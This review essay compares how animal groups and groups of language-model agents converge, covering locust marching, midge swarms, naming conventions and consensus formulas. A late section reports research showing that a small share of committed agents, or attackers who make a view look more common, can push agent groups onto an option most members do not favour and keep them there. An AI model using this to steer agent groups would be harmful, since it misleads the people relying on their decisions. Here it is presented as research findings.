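Different local rules can produce the same group behaviour, so a model that reproduces what animals do may still contain the wrong rule. Take, for example, agents marching round a ring. In Amir and colleagues' model, an agent turns round only after meeting another head-on. An alternative rule, which seems to have little in common with the first, is that agents occasionally pick another agent at random and copy its direction.

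Take N agents, n of which march clockwise, and assume that any two are equally likely to meet. If each agent copies another at rate r, the number marching clockwise rises by one at the rate

r n (N − n) / (N − 1)

and falls by one at the same rate. Under the head-on rule, there are n(N − n) pairs of opponents. If each pair meets at rate c and either agent is equally likely to turn, n rises by one at the rate c n (N − n) / 2, and again falls at the same rate. The rates are identical when c = 2r / (N − 1). A researcher who recorded only the group's direction could never tell the rules apart, however long the recording. Following individual agents would soon settle it, because under the head-on rule no agent turns without first meeting an opponent.

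The proposals for real animals are just as varied. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *Allocentric flocking*, list several ways a group can reach a common direction without a rule for copying headings, such as chasing those ahead while fleeing those behind. According to *An Alignment-Free Explanation for Collective Predator Evasion in Moving Animal Groups* (2025), attraction and repulsion alone can produce parallel groups, mills, disordered swarms and escape from predators. Couzin's simulated fish needed an alignment zone to form parallel groups and mills. Because models with and without an alignment rule can produce these two patterns, seeing either one in a real school does not show that the fish follow such a rule.

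### Why simple models work better in physics

Physicists can often trust a model that leaves out most of the details. The Ising model treats a magnet as a grid of arrows that point up or down. Near the temperature at which magnetism disappears, it correctly predicts some properties of real materials whose atoms are far more complicated. In what physicists call *universality*, conservation laws and symmetries constrain these materials so tightly that most of their differences don't affect those properties.

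The same guarantee does not hold for animals. They burn food and lose heat, so a flock does not conserve the energy or momentum of its motion. They also differ from one another and change their behavior with the situation. Simulated flocks can show universality, but we need data from real flocks to know whether they behave like any of the simulated ones.

Where universality holds, a group's pattern is the same whatever the details of its members' behaviour, so nobody can work out those details from the pattern.

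### Density or order in marching locusts

*From disorder to order in marching locusts* (Buhl, Sumpter and colleagues, 2006) reported that young desert locusts in a ring experiment changed rapidly from disordered to ordered marching above a critical density. Alignment models had predicted this change, and for years it was among the best evidence that real animals behave as the models assume.

Density and order rise together in a real group. A locust in a crowd sees more neighbours, and those neighbours also move in more similar directions, so either could make it march with them. Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues separated the two with virtual reality in *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts* (2025). A real locust walked freely on a device that kept it in place, surrounded by moving images of other locusts. The team varied the density of this virtual band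 from 1 to 64 locusts per square metre and, independently, its order from 0 to 1. They analysed 421 trials across 64 combinations.

Density had no significant effect, and the real locusts marched with well-ordered bands even at the lowest density, where a locust's nearest neighbour is typically half a metre away.

An agent that averages the headings of everyone within a fixed range should match the group's direction more closely as density rises. If the virtual band has an order of 0.5, an agent that copies one neighbour will score 0.5 on average for matching the band's direction, where 1 is a perfect match. An agent that copies the average of 16 neighbours will score about 0.94, because their deviations largely cancel out. A sixteenfold rise in density should therefore have made a large difference at intermediate levels of order. The result does not rule out copying a *fixed number* of nearest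 neighbours, as starlings may do, because that number does not change with density.

Sayin's team also re-analysed the 2006 data, allowing for statistical effects of group size, and found that order did not depend on density there either. The ring was always the same size, so denser groups were also larger. When one locust turns around, it changes the average direction of a group of five by 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1, but that of a group of fifty by only 0.04. A small group can therefore lose its direction more easily, even if its members follow one another just as closely.

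Iain Couzin, an author of both studies, told Wright that "things we thought we saw weren't there" (*Desert Locusts Follow Unexpected Motion Rules*). Buhl supplied data for the re-analysis and commented on the manuscript.

The virtual bands probably did not cover the full range of densities in the original experiment. Sayin and colleagues give the original range as 2 to 62 moving locusts per square metre. But Ariel and Ayali (2015), in *Locust Collective Motion and Its Modeling*, describe groups of up to 120 in a ring 80 centimetres across, which covers at most half a square metre. That is more than 200 locusts per square metre, counting those standing still. Low densities are still the more important test, because Buhl's team reported disorder there.

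A larger limitation is that the virtual locusts kept their headings whatever the real one did. The trials therefore show how a locust responds to a band that is already ordered, but not whether a sparse group of real locusts would become ordered on its own.

### Copying headings or chasing neighbours

Field experiments had already narrowed down which senses locusts use. In early 2020, Sayin's team took young locusts from marching bands in Kenya, altered their senses, marked them and put them back. The 114 with their eyes completely painted over moved in random directions, even though they kept bumping into their neighbours. Another 89 had clipped antennae, which removed their sense of smell, and 54 had paint only over the parts of the eye that detect polarised light. Both groups marched with the band, as did 110 untreated locusts. Locusts therefore need vision to march together, and touch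 cannot replace it.

One way locusts could use vision to move with their neighbours is the optomotor response, a reflex that makes many animals turn to follow a moving scene. To test this, the team compared locusts reared in a crowd with locusts reared alone, which normally avoid others. Both kinds turned to follow moving dots, the solitary ones slightly more strongly, but only the crowd-reared locusts marched with a virtual band. The reflex is therefore not enough to make a locust march, although solitary locusts might be overriding it.

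To test the reflex and explicit alignment more directly, the researchers placed each of 50 locusts midway between two parallel virtual bands marching in the same direction, 8 or 50 centimetres away on each side. If a locust copies headings or follows the moving scene, it should march alongside the bands. Attraction to the left and right bands should roughly cancel out. Instead, most locusts turned towards one band or the other, at right angles to the direction of the march.

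The team made each virtual locust disappear after a tenth of a second to keep the real locust from fixing on one individual. This preserved the overall movement, but a real locust might need longer to judge which way a neighbour is heading. If so, the trial would underestimate how strongly locusts align with their neighbours.

Sayin and colleagues explain these choices with a *ring attractor*, a circle of nerve cells that each represent a direction. A neighbour excites the cells for the direction in which the locust sees it, and the model doesn't represent which way the neighbour is heading. Nearby cells excite one another and distant ones inhibit one another, so activity usually settles into one peak and the locust heads in that direction.

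Suppose each neighbour produces a bell-shaped peak with a standard deviation of 30 degrees. If two equal peaks are no more than two standard deviations (60 degrees) apart, they merge into one halfway between them. If they are further apart, they stay separate and compete. In another trial, 11 locusts followed two virtual locusts walking side by side. They tended to stay midway between the leaders when the leaders were close together, and to follow one of them when the leaders were far apart. The parallel bands were on opposite sides of the locust, about 180 degrees apart, so it had to choose between them.

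This is good evidence that locusts can choose between neighbours instead of averaging them, but weaker evidence for the ring itself, because other mechanisms could also make a locust choose one target. Biologists have found ring-shaped networks for direction in fruit flies, but have not yet described the circuits that locusts use to pursue their neighbours. *A weighted model of perception and decision-making between targets of finite size* (Strickland, 2026) suggests experiments that could help measure the network's properties from behaviour.

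Chasing neighbours must also produce a common direction in a group that starts without one. In Salahshour and Couzin's simulations, this happened only if agents stored their neighbours' directions relative to the outside world (such as "north-east"), not just relative to their own bodies (such as "to my right"). Insects can keep track of outside directions using the sun, distant landmarks and polarised light.

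The Kenyan locusts that could not detect polarised light still marched, but they had the other cues and were in a band that already had a direction. A better test would be to remove all the cues for a whole group and see whether it could still agree on a direction.

Locusts may also use different rules at different times. Ariel and Ayali suggest that the threat of cannibalism might matter when marching begins in the morning, and less once the band is moving. An earlier idea was that locusts march to escape cannibals behind them and to catch the locusts ahead. Hunger does affect how far locusts march, but Ariel and Ayali object that locusts seldom attack healthy, active companions, and that many marchers stop for long periods, which would be dangerous if they were fleeing.

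No outside group seems to have published a repeat of the virtual-reality trials yet, so the case against explicit alignment in locusts rests largely on one team's experiments, although that team tested the question in several independent ways.

### Midges that miss the predicted exponent

Male midges gather at dusk in swarms that hover over a landmark. The midges in a swarm have almost no common direction, but in the wild their velocities are correlated over distances that grow with the size of the swarm. This made the Vicsek model, with slightly too much noise for the group to align, a plausible explanation.

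One way to test a proposed rule for midge swarms is to compare the distance ξ over which the midges' movements are correlated with the time τ for which the correlation lasts. Near a threshold, physicists expect τ to grow in proportion to ξ^z, where z depends on the kind of interaction. The Vicsek model gives z = 2, according to *Collective animal motion* (Bonilla and González-Albaladejo, 2026). Field data give 1.37 or 1.16, depending on how researchers fit the line. If the distance doubles, the correlation should last four times as long under the model, but in real swarms it lasts only 2.6 or 2.2 times as long.

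The exponent comes from a narrow range of swarm sizes, from 69 to 781 midges. Since ξ grows roughly as the cube root of the number of midges, its largest value should be only about 2.2 times its smallest. Correlations should then last about five times as long in the largest swarms as in the smallest if z = 2, and about three times as long if z = 1.37. The data can probably distinguish these two values of z, but they cannot confirm that τ follows a power of ξ over a wide range. The data also combine several species and many days.

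Two modified models come much closer to the field data. In one, turning has inertia, so a midge keeps turning for a while after a push, which gives z = 1.35. In the other, each midge aligns with its neighbours but is also pulled towards the swarm's centre, less strongly vertically than sideways. Bonilla and González-Albaladejo obtained z = 1.33 or 1.17 from this model, depending on which of the two fitting methods from the field data they used.

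The two models use different rules, but z alone cannot distinguish them. A second exponent, which describes how ξ changes with the spacing between midges, helps more. Its measured value is 0.35 ± 0.10. The model with inertia gives 0.75, and the model with the central pull gives 0.36.

The central pull is not itself a local rule, because a midge would have to know where the centre is. But hearing could produce the pull without that knowledge. Midges respond to the sound of one another's wings, which fades with the square of distance, as gravity does. If each midge is drawn towards every sound in proportion to its loudness, the attractions inside a round, evenly filled swarm add up to a single pull towards the centre that grows with distance from it.

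In laboratory swarms, midges' velocities are related only over about three body lengths, and models in which midges respond to a shared pull but not to each other reproduce much of the swarms' behaviour. Bonilla and González-Albaladejo's model does not yet explain why wild swarms differ. One proposal is that wind and other disturbances push wild midges around together, in which case part of the apparent interaction between them would come from outside the swarm.

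### Jackdaws with more than one rule

Jackdaws choose their neighbours differently when flying to a roost than when mobbing a predator, so a model fitted to one kind of flock would fail on the other.

Members of the same flock can follow different rules too. Jackdaws pair for life, and in flocks flying to the roost, paired birds respond to three or four neighbours while unpaired birds respond to seven or eight. If 40% of a flock were paired, the average would be about six, which matches neither group. A simulation in which every bird responded to six neighbours might still produce a convincing flock.

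### Rules that simulated agents learn

Researchers can let simulated agents learn a rule instead of assuming one themselves. In *Modelling collective motion based on the principle of agency*, Ried, Müller and Briegel (2019) put 10, 40 or 70 agents on a ring of 80 places. Each agent sensed whether most neighbours within five places were moving in its direction or the opposite one, and the size of that majority, up to a margin of two. It then kept going or turned round, at first at random. Whenever it ended up moving with the majority of its neighbours, it received a reward that made it more likely to repeat that choice in the same situation. Old rewards gradually lost their effect.

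The agents learned to march together within a few hundred steps. Groups of 10 stayed disordered, groups of 40 marched together but sometimes reversed direction, and groups of 70 kept one direction for long periods, much as Buhl's team had described for locusts.

The agents learned to keep going with a majority more reliably than they learned to turn round when the majority was going the other way. This is because members of a group that usually agrees get little practice at being outnumbered. With the paper's rate of forgetting, an agent that meets a situation in half of all steps ends up making the rewarded choice over 99% of the time, compared with about 84% for an agent that meets it in one step in a hundred.

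Ried and colleagues had also programmed agents with a symmetrical rule, which produced the same three kinds of marching. Making agents respond more decisively had much the same effect on the group as adding more agents. A change from disorder to order could therefore come from a change in individual behaviour or in density.

The reward already favoured alignment, so the experiment does not show that locusts learn to align. Rewarding agents for finding food or avoiding attack would better test whether alignment develops when it is not itself rewarded. If Sayin's re-analysis is right, the agents also reproduced a density effect that was absent in Buhl's locusts.

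### What each method can rule out

Comparing a simulation with a group's overall pattern can eliminate rules that fail to produce the pattern, but it can't distinguish between the rules that do. Tracking individuals can eliminate more, because researchers can measure how an animal's turning depends on its neighbours' positions and headings. *Closed-loop real-virtual interactions validate 3D model of social coordination in fish* recounts that tracking has revealed separate alignment and attraction responses in fish that swim in bursts. The locust result therefore does not necessarily apply to other animals.

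Tracking can also test who influences whom. *On the integration of collective motion and temporal synchrony in animal collectives* describes fish groups in which a network of who can see whom explains influence better than a fixed distance or a fixed number of neighbours.

But in tracking data, an animal that chases its neighbour can look like one that copies its neighbour's heading. Suppose one locust walks 10 centimetres behind another, both at 5 centimetres per second, and the leader turns by 30 degrees. If the follower copies the leader's heading, it turns by 30 degrees at once. If it heads for the leader's position, it has turned only about 15 degrees after one second, but it gradually approaches 30. Researchers who compare headings over several seconds would find alignment in both cases. Two animals can also turn together because both have seen the same wall or predator.

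Virtual reality avoids the second problem, because the experimenter decides when the virtual neighbour turns. It also allows arrangements that seldom occur naturally, such as a locust exactly between two bands. Its weakness is that the virtual animals often don't respond to the real one. In newer experiments with fish, the virtual fish does respond, following a model that researchers have fitted to tracking data. If the pair swim together differently from two real fish, the model is missing something, but even if they swim the same way, another model might do as well.

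Researchers who compare fitted models can rank only the candidates somebody has thought of. A rule can also fit individual choices closely but fail to reproduce the group's behaviour, as happened with the best-fitting rule for turtle ants. A convincing rule has to predict how individuals respond in new situations and produce the right group behaviour.

### What simple models can still establish

Several physicists defended the Vicsek model after the locust study appeared. Alexandre Solon of Sorbonne University told Wright that nobody would expect the model to describe such situations accurately, since it is meant to capture properties that many different systems share. Suraj Shankar of the University of Michigan agreed about its purpose but thought that learning how a simple model is wrong could help make it useful.

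This defence works well for the trial with two bands, because Vicsek's agents are not attracted to one another and were never meant to predict how an insect chooses between two groups. It works less well for density, since the onset of order in denser groups is the kind of general property the model is supposed to capture.

In either case, the model shows that copying neighbours' headings is enough to give a group a common direction, even if no locust does it. Simple models can also show that an ingredient is unnecessary, as the attraction-only models do for alignment. They also give experimenters definite predictions to test.

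The actual rule matters for locust control, however. If marching depends on a critical density, thinning out a band could stop it. If locusts instead respond to seeing others moving in the same direction, as Sayin's experiments suggest, the survivors may keep marching as long as they can still see such movement.

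## How language-model agents come to agree

Language-model agents are easier to study than locusts. To find out which rule a locust follows, researchers had to paint over its eyes or surround it with virtual neighbours. With a language-model agent, they can describe any situation and ask for its choice hundreds of times, then check whether the measured rule explains what a group of such agents does.

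*AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) studies a very simple group decision. Each agent holds one of two meaningless options, labelled k and z, and the group starts evenly split. One agent at a time, picked at random, sees a list of all the other agents and their options, then replies with the option it supports. It has no memory of earlier choices, gets no reward, and is not told to agree with anyone. The experimenters kept swapping the labels at random, in case a model was biased toward one letter.

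In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, within an average of ten choices per agent. Agents running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never reached full agreement.

Let m be the group's average opinion, which is 1 if everyone holds the first option, −1 if everyone holds the second, and 0 if the group is evenly split. An agent picks the first option with probability

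P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the pull of the majority. If 60 agents in 100 hold the first option, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 1 then picks that option 60% of the time, and one with β = 3 picks it 77% of the time. At β = 0, every choice is a coin toss. The curve fitted nine of the ten models tested. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, leaned slightly against small majorities.

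### Two thresholds

The new opinion of an agent that has just chosen is tanh(βm) on average. If each agent chooses about once per unit of time, m therefore changes at the rate

dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m

When m is small, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so m changes at a rate of about (β − 1)m. A small majority grows if β is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. Growth stops where m = tanh(βm). For β = 1.5, this happens at m = 0.86, when 93% of the agents hold the same option.

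Full agreement needs a stronger pull. Even when everyone agrees, an agent asked to choose again will dissent with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one when β exceeds

β = (ln N) / 2

which is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Below this threshold, the group agrees completely only if all the dissenters happen to come round together. At β = 1.5, about 7% of agents dissent. If they did so independently, a group of 50 would be unanimous at about one moment in 40, but a group of 500 at only one in 10¹⁶. The wait for full agreement grows exponentially with the size of the group below the threshold, and only with its logarithm above.

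The threshold is approximate. De Marzo's team derived it by working out when ordinary fluctuations are large enough to bring the agents to full agreement. Their condition gives (ln 2N)/2, which they simplified to (ln N)/2. For 50 agents, the unsimplified formula gives 2.30.

### How large a group can agree

For most of the models, β fell as the group grew, while the β needed for full agreement rose. The size at which the two meet is the largest group that can be expected to agree. The team estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. Using (ln 2N)/2 would lower these limits by at most half.

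Some models follow the majority only weakly, but an inability to count does not explain this. When asked for the more common letter in nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. The wording of the prompt matters more. Two of five wordings gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve, so β depends on the prompt as well as the model.

All ten models date from 2023 or 2024. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models, most of them newer, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3. The same curve fitted almost all of them after the team added a term for each model's own preference between the options. β held steady or rose as group size increased from 20 to 500, so the size limit may not apply to newer models. None of the nine is among the strongest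 models of late 2026.

How an agent responds to one neighbour can be a poor guide to what its group will do. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026), groups of Claude or GPT agents converged, while groups of DeepSeek, Gemini or Qwen agents resisted. Yet DeepSeek agents moved the furthest towards a single neighbour, and Claude and GPT agents moved the least.

### Agreement, locality and intelligence

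De Marzo's groups have no leader, but each agent sees the choices of the whole group, so the agents do not follow a local rule. The mean-field approximation is almost exact here, whereas for ants and flocks it is a simplification. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) examined when simple fitted formulas can stand in for language-model agents. The formulas' error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N if all the agents respond to the same group-wide figure, but it may not shrink at all if they respond only to their neighbours. The two thresholds may therefore not hold for agents that see only part of their group.

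The agreement is also not collective intelligence, since neither option is better and there is no performance to measure. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, De Marzo told Öz (2026) that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

The "human scale" in the study's title is Dunbar's number, a disputed estimate of how many people can maintain a stable social group, usually put at 150 to 300. People in such groups know one another, whereas the agents only read a list of letters. De Marzo's team did not give people the same task, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether agents are better than people at agreeing.

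An experiment in which agents have neighbours and questions have right answers comes closer to collective intelligence. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,600 groups, typically of 32 agents, run on four fairly small models. Over eight rounds, each agent read messages from its neighbours in a network and answered again. Each message gave an answer and one reason for it.

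On mathematics questions, discussion made the groups more accurate on average, because majorities switched from wrong to correct answers more often than from correct to wrong ones. In the model that El's team fitted to the data, agents with the correct answer influenced their neighbours more, somewhat as honeybee scouts dance longer for better nest sites. This may be because correct answers are easier to argue for, which could be tested by repeating the experiment with agents sharing their answers but not their reasons. On political statements, which had no correct answer, discussion often moved the groups towards the political right.

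### Conventions from games between pairs

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used a game with a local rule. Two agents, picked at random from a group of 24, each choose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers its last five games, and its instructions do not mention a wider group.

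With each of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one name, and with three of them this took about 15 rounds or less. Groups of 200 agents also settled on a single name. The mechanism is positive feedback, since a common name produces more matches and agents usually keep a name that has just matched. In a version with two names, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 70B kept their name after 99.4% of matches and changed it after 97.3% of failures.

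The groups chose some names more often than others, even when single agents had no detectable preference. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. By their third game, they picked it 56% of the time. Much of the difference came from agents that had failed twice. Those that had tried M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while those that had tried Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time.

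The bias is therefore present in each agent's rule but does not show until the agent has a history, so researchers have to test a single agent with many possible histories to find it. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested four models this way on eleven pairs of words. They recorded how likely each model was to choose either word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups. The simulations closely matched groups of real language-model agents. The collective bias is emergent in the sense that single agents tested without a history do not show it, but not in Anderson's stronger sense, because it can be predicted from their rule.

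Interaction between agents could strengthen a preference, create one, or reverse it. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Outcomes became more predictable as groups grew, and above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

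Larger groups are more predictable because random differences between agents' choices average out. If each agent has a 0.52 probability of choosing a particular word first, that word has a majority of first choices about 58% of the time in a group of 25, and about 98% of the time in a group of 2,500. Positive feedback then amplifies whichever majority appears.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that a convention is a norm only if similar groups could have settled on a different one. By that definition, a shared word stops being a norm once the group is so large that it would inevitably settle on that word. Anagnou and Salge also object that the experimenters rewarded agents for matching, so the game shows that agents can sustain a convention when they have a reason to, but not which conventions they would form on their own.

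De Marzo's agents followed the majority without any reward, so that objection does not apply to them. They may have learned to conform from human writing. Anagnou and Salge cite a 2026 experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models voted on questions with no correct answer. Five of the six models conformed more when there were social reasons to do so, such as a named ballot instead of a secret one.

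### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery's team also tested how firmly groups hold to a convention. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only one name, then introduced agents that always used the other. To convert the rest, these committed agents had to make up anywhere from 2% to 67% of the group.

The lowest threshold was 2% for Llama 3 70B, or one agent in a group of 48. The highest, for Llama 2 70B, was at least half the group. Groups running Llama 3.1 70B gave up their less favoured name without any committed agents. A 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues found a threshold of about 25% in groups of people.

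The favoured name took more committed agents to overturn because agents biased towards a name return to it more readily after a failed match. The figures don't rank the models fairly, because Llama 3 agents remembered three games instead of five. A shorter memory probably makes a convention easier to overturn, since a few failures can fill it.

Agents may also be able to impose a convention without being committed to it. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), groups that mixed models from seven families tended to adopt the name used by the stronger model. Larger models more consistently repeated the majority name in their memory, which pulled the others towards it.

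### Groups of people and agents

A steady minority can also influence people. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and language-model agents together in groups of 24 to describe the same ambiguous shape for 40 rounds. In each round, randomly paired participants wrote separate descriptions, then saw each other's and a similarity score. The researchers measured consensus by the average similarity of the final descriptions.

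| Share of agents | Consensus | Change from people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | +8% |
| 33.3% | 0.53 | −23% |
| 50% | 0.59 | −15% |
| 75% | 0.725 | +4% |

Three agents among 21 people seemed to help the group converge. The group settled on a human way of seeing the shape, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With eight or twelve agents, neither side fully adapted to the other. With eighteen agents, the group converged again, but on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

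The agents had two advantages. They ran the same model, so their first descriptions were alike, and they changed their wording less than people did. When Chen's team used a smaller model in groups with 33.3% agents, consensus rose from 0.534 to 0.725. The smaller model's wording was less consistent, so it influenced people less. The shares of agents at which consensus falls and recovers therefore depend on the model.

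People said they were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, except in the group with 75% agents. But they agreed less with that group's final description, which suggests they were conforming without being convinced.

The main weakness is that the study seems to have used only one group at each proportion of agents, judging by the reported counts and test statistics. The statistical tests also treat the members of each group as independent, although they influenced one another throughout. Early chance events can determine where a group ends up, as they do for ants choosing between two equal branches, so the dip in the middle might not appear in other groups. Confirming it would require several groups at each proportion.

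### How sound members can settle on a bad option

Suppose every agent in a group prefers the better of two options but also follows the majority. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues described this with the rule

P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

where P(m) is now the probability of choosing the better option, and h is the strength of the agent's own preference for it. If β = 3 and h = 0.4, an agent that sees an evenly split group chooses the better option 92% of the time. A group of such agents that starts evenly split will almost certainly choose well.

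The outcome is different if most of the group starts with the worse option. With these values, m stops changing when 96% of the agents hold the worse option, because the pull of the majority outweighs each agent's preference. In a large group, this state attracts any starting point where more than about 84% hold the worse option. From a smaller majority, the group recovers. The bad state exists only if β is above 1 and h is below

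h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit h_c is 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3, so the more strongly agents follow the majority, the stronger their own preference must be to rule out a bad outcome.

The team tested this with 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B. When the agents started evenly split, they consistently came to favour "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 90% started with "biological sex classification", almost every group stayed with it. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels ended up with renewable energy from every starting point.

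For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the 100 pairs of opinions fell in the range where a group can get stuck on the option its members do not favour. The share was about 60% for the Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo's team call this "collective misalignment", but it is a bad outcome only when the option the members favour is right, and many of the pairs are contested political questions or matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs.

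Added agents can also push a group into such a state. When the experimenters added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50, the group switched to that option and kept it after the added agents were removed. For some pairs of opinions, fewer than one committed agent for every ten ordinary ones would be enough to cause the switch. The agents remember nothing between choices, so past events affect the group only through the agents' current opinions, much as they affect Couzin's simulated fish through their current headings.

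Attackers do not need many agents if they can make their side look larger, for example by posting more often, because agents respond to the majority they see. Even without an attacker, a group could stay with a reasonable first choice after a better option appears, just as ants stay on a long branch after a shorter one opens.

Giving agents reasons as well as a count of opinions may help them recover, as it perhaps did in El's mathematics groups, but they can still follow a majority to a worse answer. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that language-model agents move towards their peers' answers more strongly than people do. In discussions where some answers were better than others, following a worse majority even once could turn a group's gain into a loss. The agent that switches may have held the best answer in the group, and the others then no longer hear that answer from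 it.

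## How language-model agents share work without a coordinator

Agents that agree on what to do must still divide the work, keep out of one another's way and use one another's results. Ants manage this with only short-range senses, so one way to test language-model agents is to limit what they can see and say to a similar degree.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests language-model agents with SwarmBench, a set of five tasks on a grid. Each agent sees the 5-by-5 block of squares around it and a record of its last five rounds. It can also broadcast an anonymous message of up to 120 characters to the agents in view. Every agent also knows its own coordinates and the group's score, so its information is not strictly local.

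In Pursuit, the agents score by surrounding a faster prey on all four sides. In Synchronization, they must all switch a light on, then all switch it off, and so on. In Foraging, they carry food to a nest. In Flocking, despite its name, they form a given shape, such as a hollow square. In Transport, at least five agents have to push a block out of an exit before anyone can leave.

Thirteen models attempted each task five times. These are the average scores for six of them:

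| Model | Pursuit | Synchronization | Foraging | Flocking | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 9.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 5.6 | 0 |

The tasks use different units, so only scores in the same column are comparable. No model led on every task, and some scores varied widely between runs. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 12.6 in Synchronization has a standard deviation of 9.6.

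Eleven models never scored on Transport. The standard deviations for the other two, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are exactly twice their averages. With five runs per model and no negative scores, this happens only if four of the five runs scored zero. Agents therefore escaped in only 2 of 65 runs.

Ruan and colleagues tested one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with different fields of view and group sizes. Widening the view from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 squares helped in Pursuit, Synchronization, Foraging and Flocking. A 7-by-7 view added little, and in an easier version of Transport it did slightly worse than 5 by 5, perhaps because the longer prompt made the important details harder to pick out. Larger groups pushed the block better but foraged worse. In Pursuit, 12 agents did better than 8 or 16.

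Crowding probably explains the decline in foraging. Agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet jammed together where they blocked the way to food or the nest. When Dussutour's ants crowd a branch, they push one another onto the emptier one, but nothing similar relieved the jams on the grid. Some Gemini agents formed a cluster and shared information only with one another. Others found the nest, then spent more than five rounds elsewhere and had to search for it again.

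Overall, the content of messages predicted a group's success only weakly, and less well than how the agents moved and how often they pushed together. In Pursuit, however, the best single predictor was the proportion of digits in the messages, which may reflect agents sharing coordinates. In Synchronization, it was the length of the messages. Messages also influenced individual agents. In several tasks, they predicted an agent's next move better than its own view did.

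These are correlations, and a direct test would remove the messages. *Waggle* (2026), which develops a single local rule for all the agents in a language-model swarm, includes this test. Groups of 16 averaged 5.4 in Flocking and 0 in Transport without messages, compared with 6.0 and 0.25 with ordinary messages. Messages helped a little, but Transport was still hard.

SwarmBench tested models from early 2025 or earlier. Current models are far more capable individually, but that may not be enough for them to coordinate well. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested newer models in long, open-ended games and found that skill at individual tasks did not guarantee progress on tasks that required coordination.

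### A store that nobody said was shared

SwarmBench's prompt tells agents to collaborate. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents would use one another's work without knowing that other agents were there. In each run, four agents using the same model shared a store where they could list entry names, read entries and write entries. The prompt described the store as a place to save intermediate work and did not mention other agents.

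Two of the agents had self-contained sums, and the other two each had half of a calculation. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the result by C_A, a number it did not have. Its partner could work out that C_A was 39 but did not have the 34. Neither could reach the answer, 1,326, except by guessing or finding the other's number in the store.

The table shows how many runs included each step, leaving out runs that technical faults spoiled:

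| Model | One of the pair wrote to the store | An agent read another's entry | Both answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 of 50 | 50 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-5 nano | 49 of 49 | 45 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34 of 49 | 26 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 96 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 50 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 50 | 0 | 0 |
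| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 | 0 |

The models differed mainly in whether they wrote anything to the store. Nearly all of them looked in it, and when an agent listed the entries and saw one from another agent, it almost always read it. To check that the low-scoring models could use an entry, the team put each half-result in the store beforehand. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had never written one, then succeeded in all 50 runs.

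Another control replaced the shared store with a private one for each agent but left the prompt unchanged. GPT-6 Astra's successes fell from 49 of 50 runs to none. When a second researcher in the same group rebuilt the system from a written protocol, without seeing the original, successes fell from 47 to none. The shared entries were therefore necessary for success.

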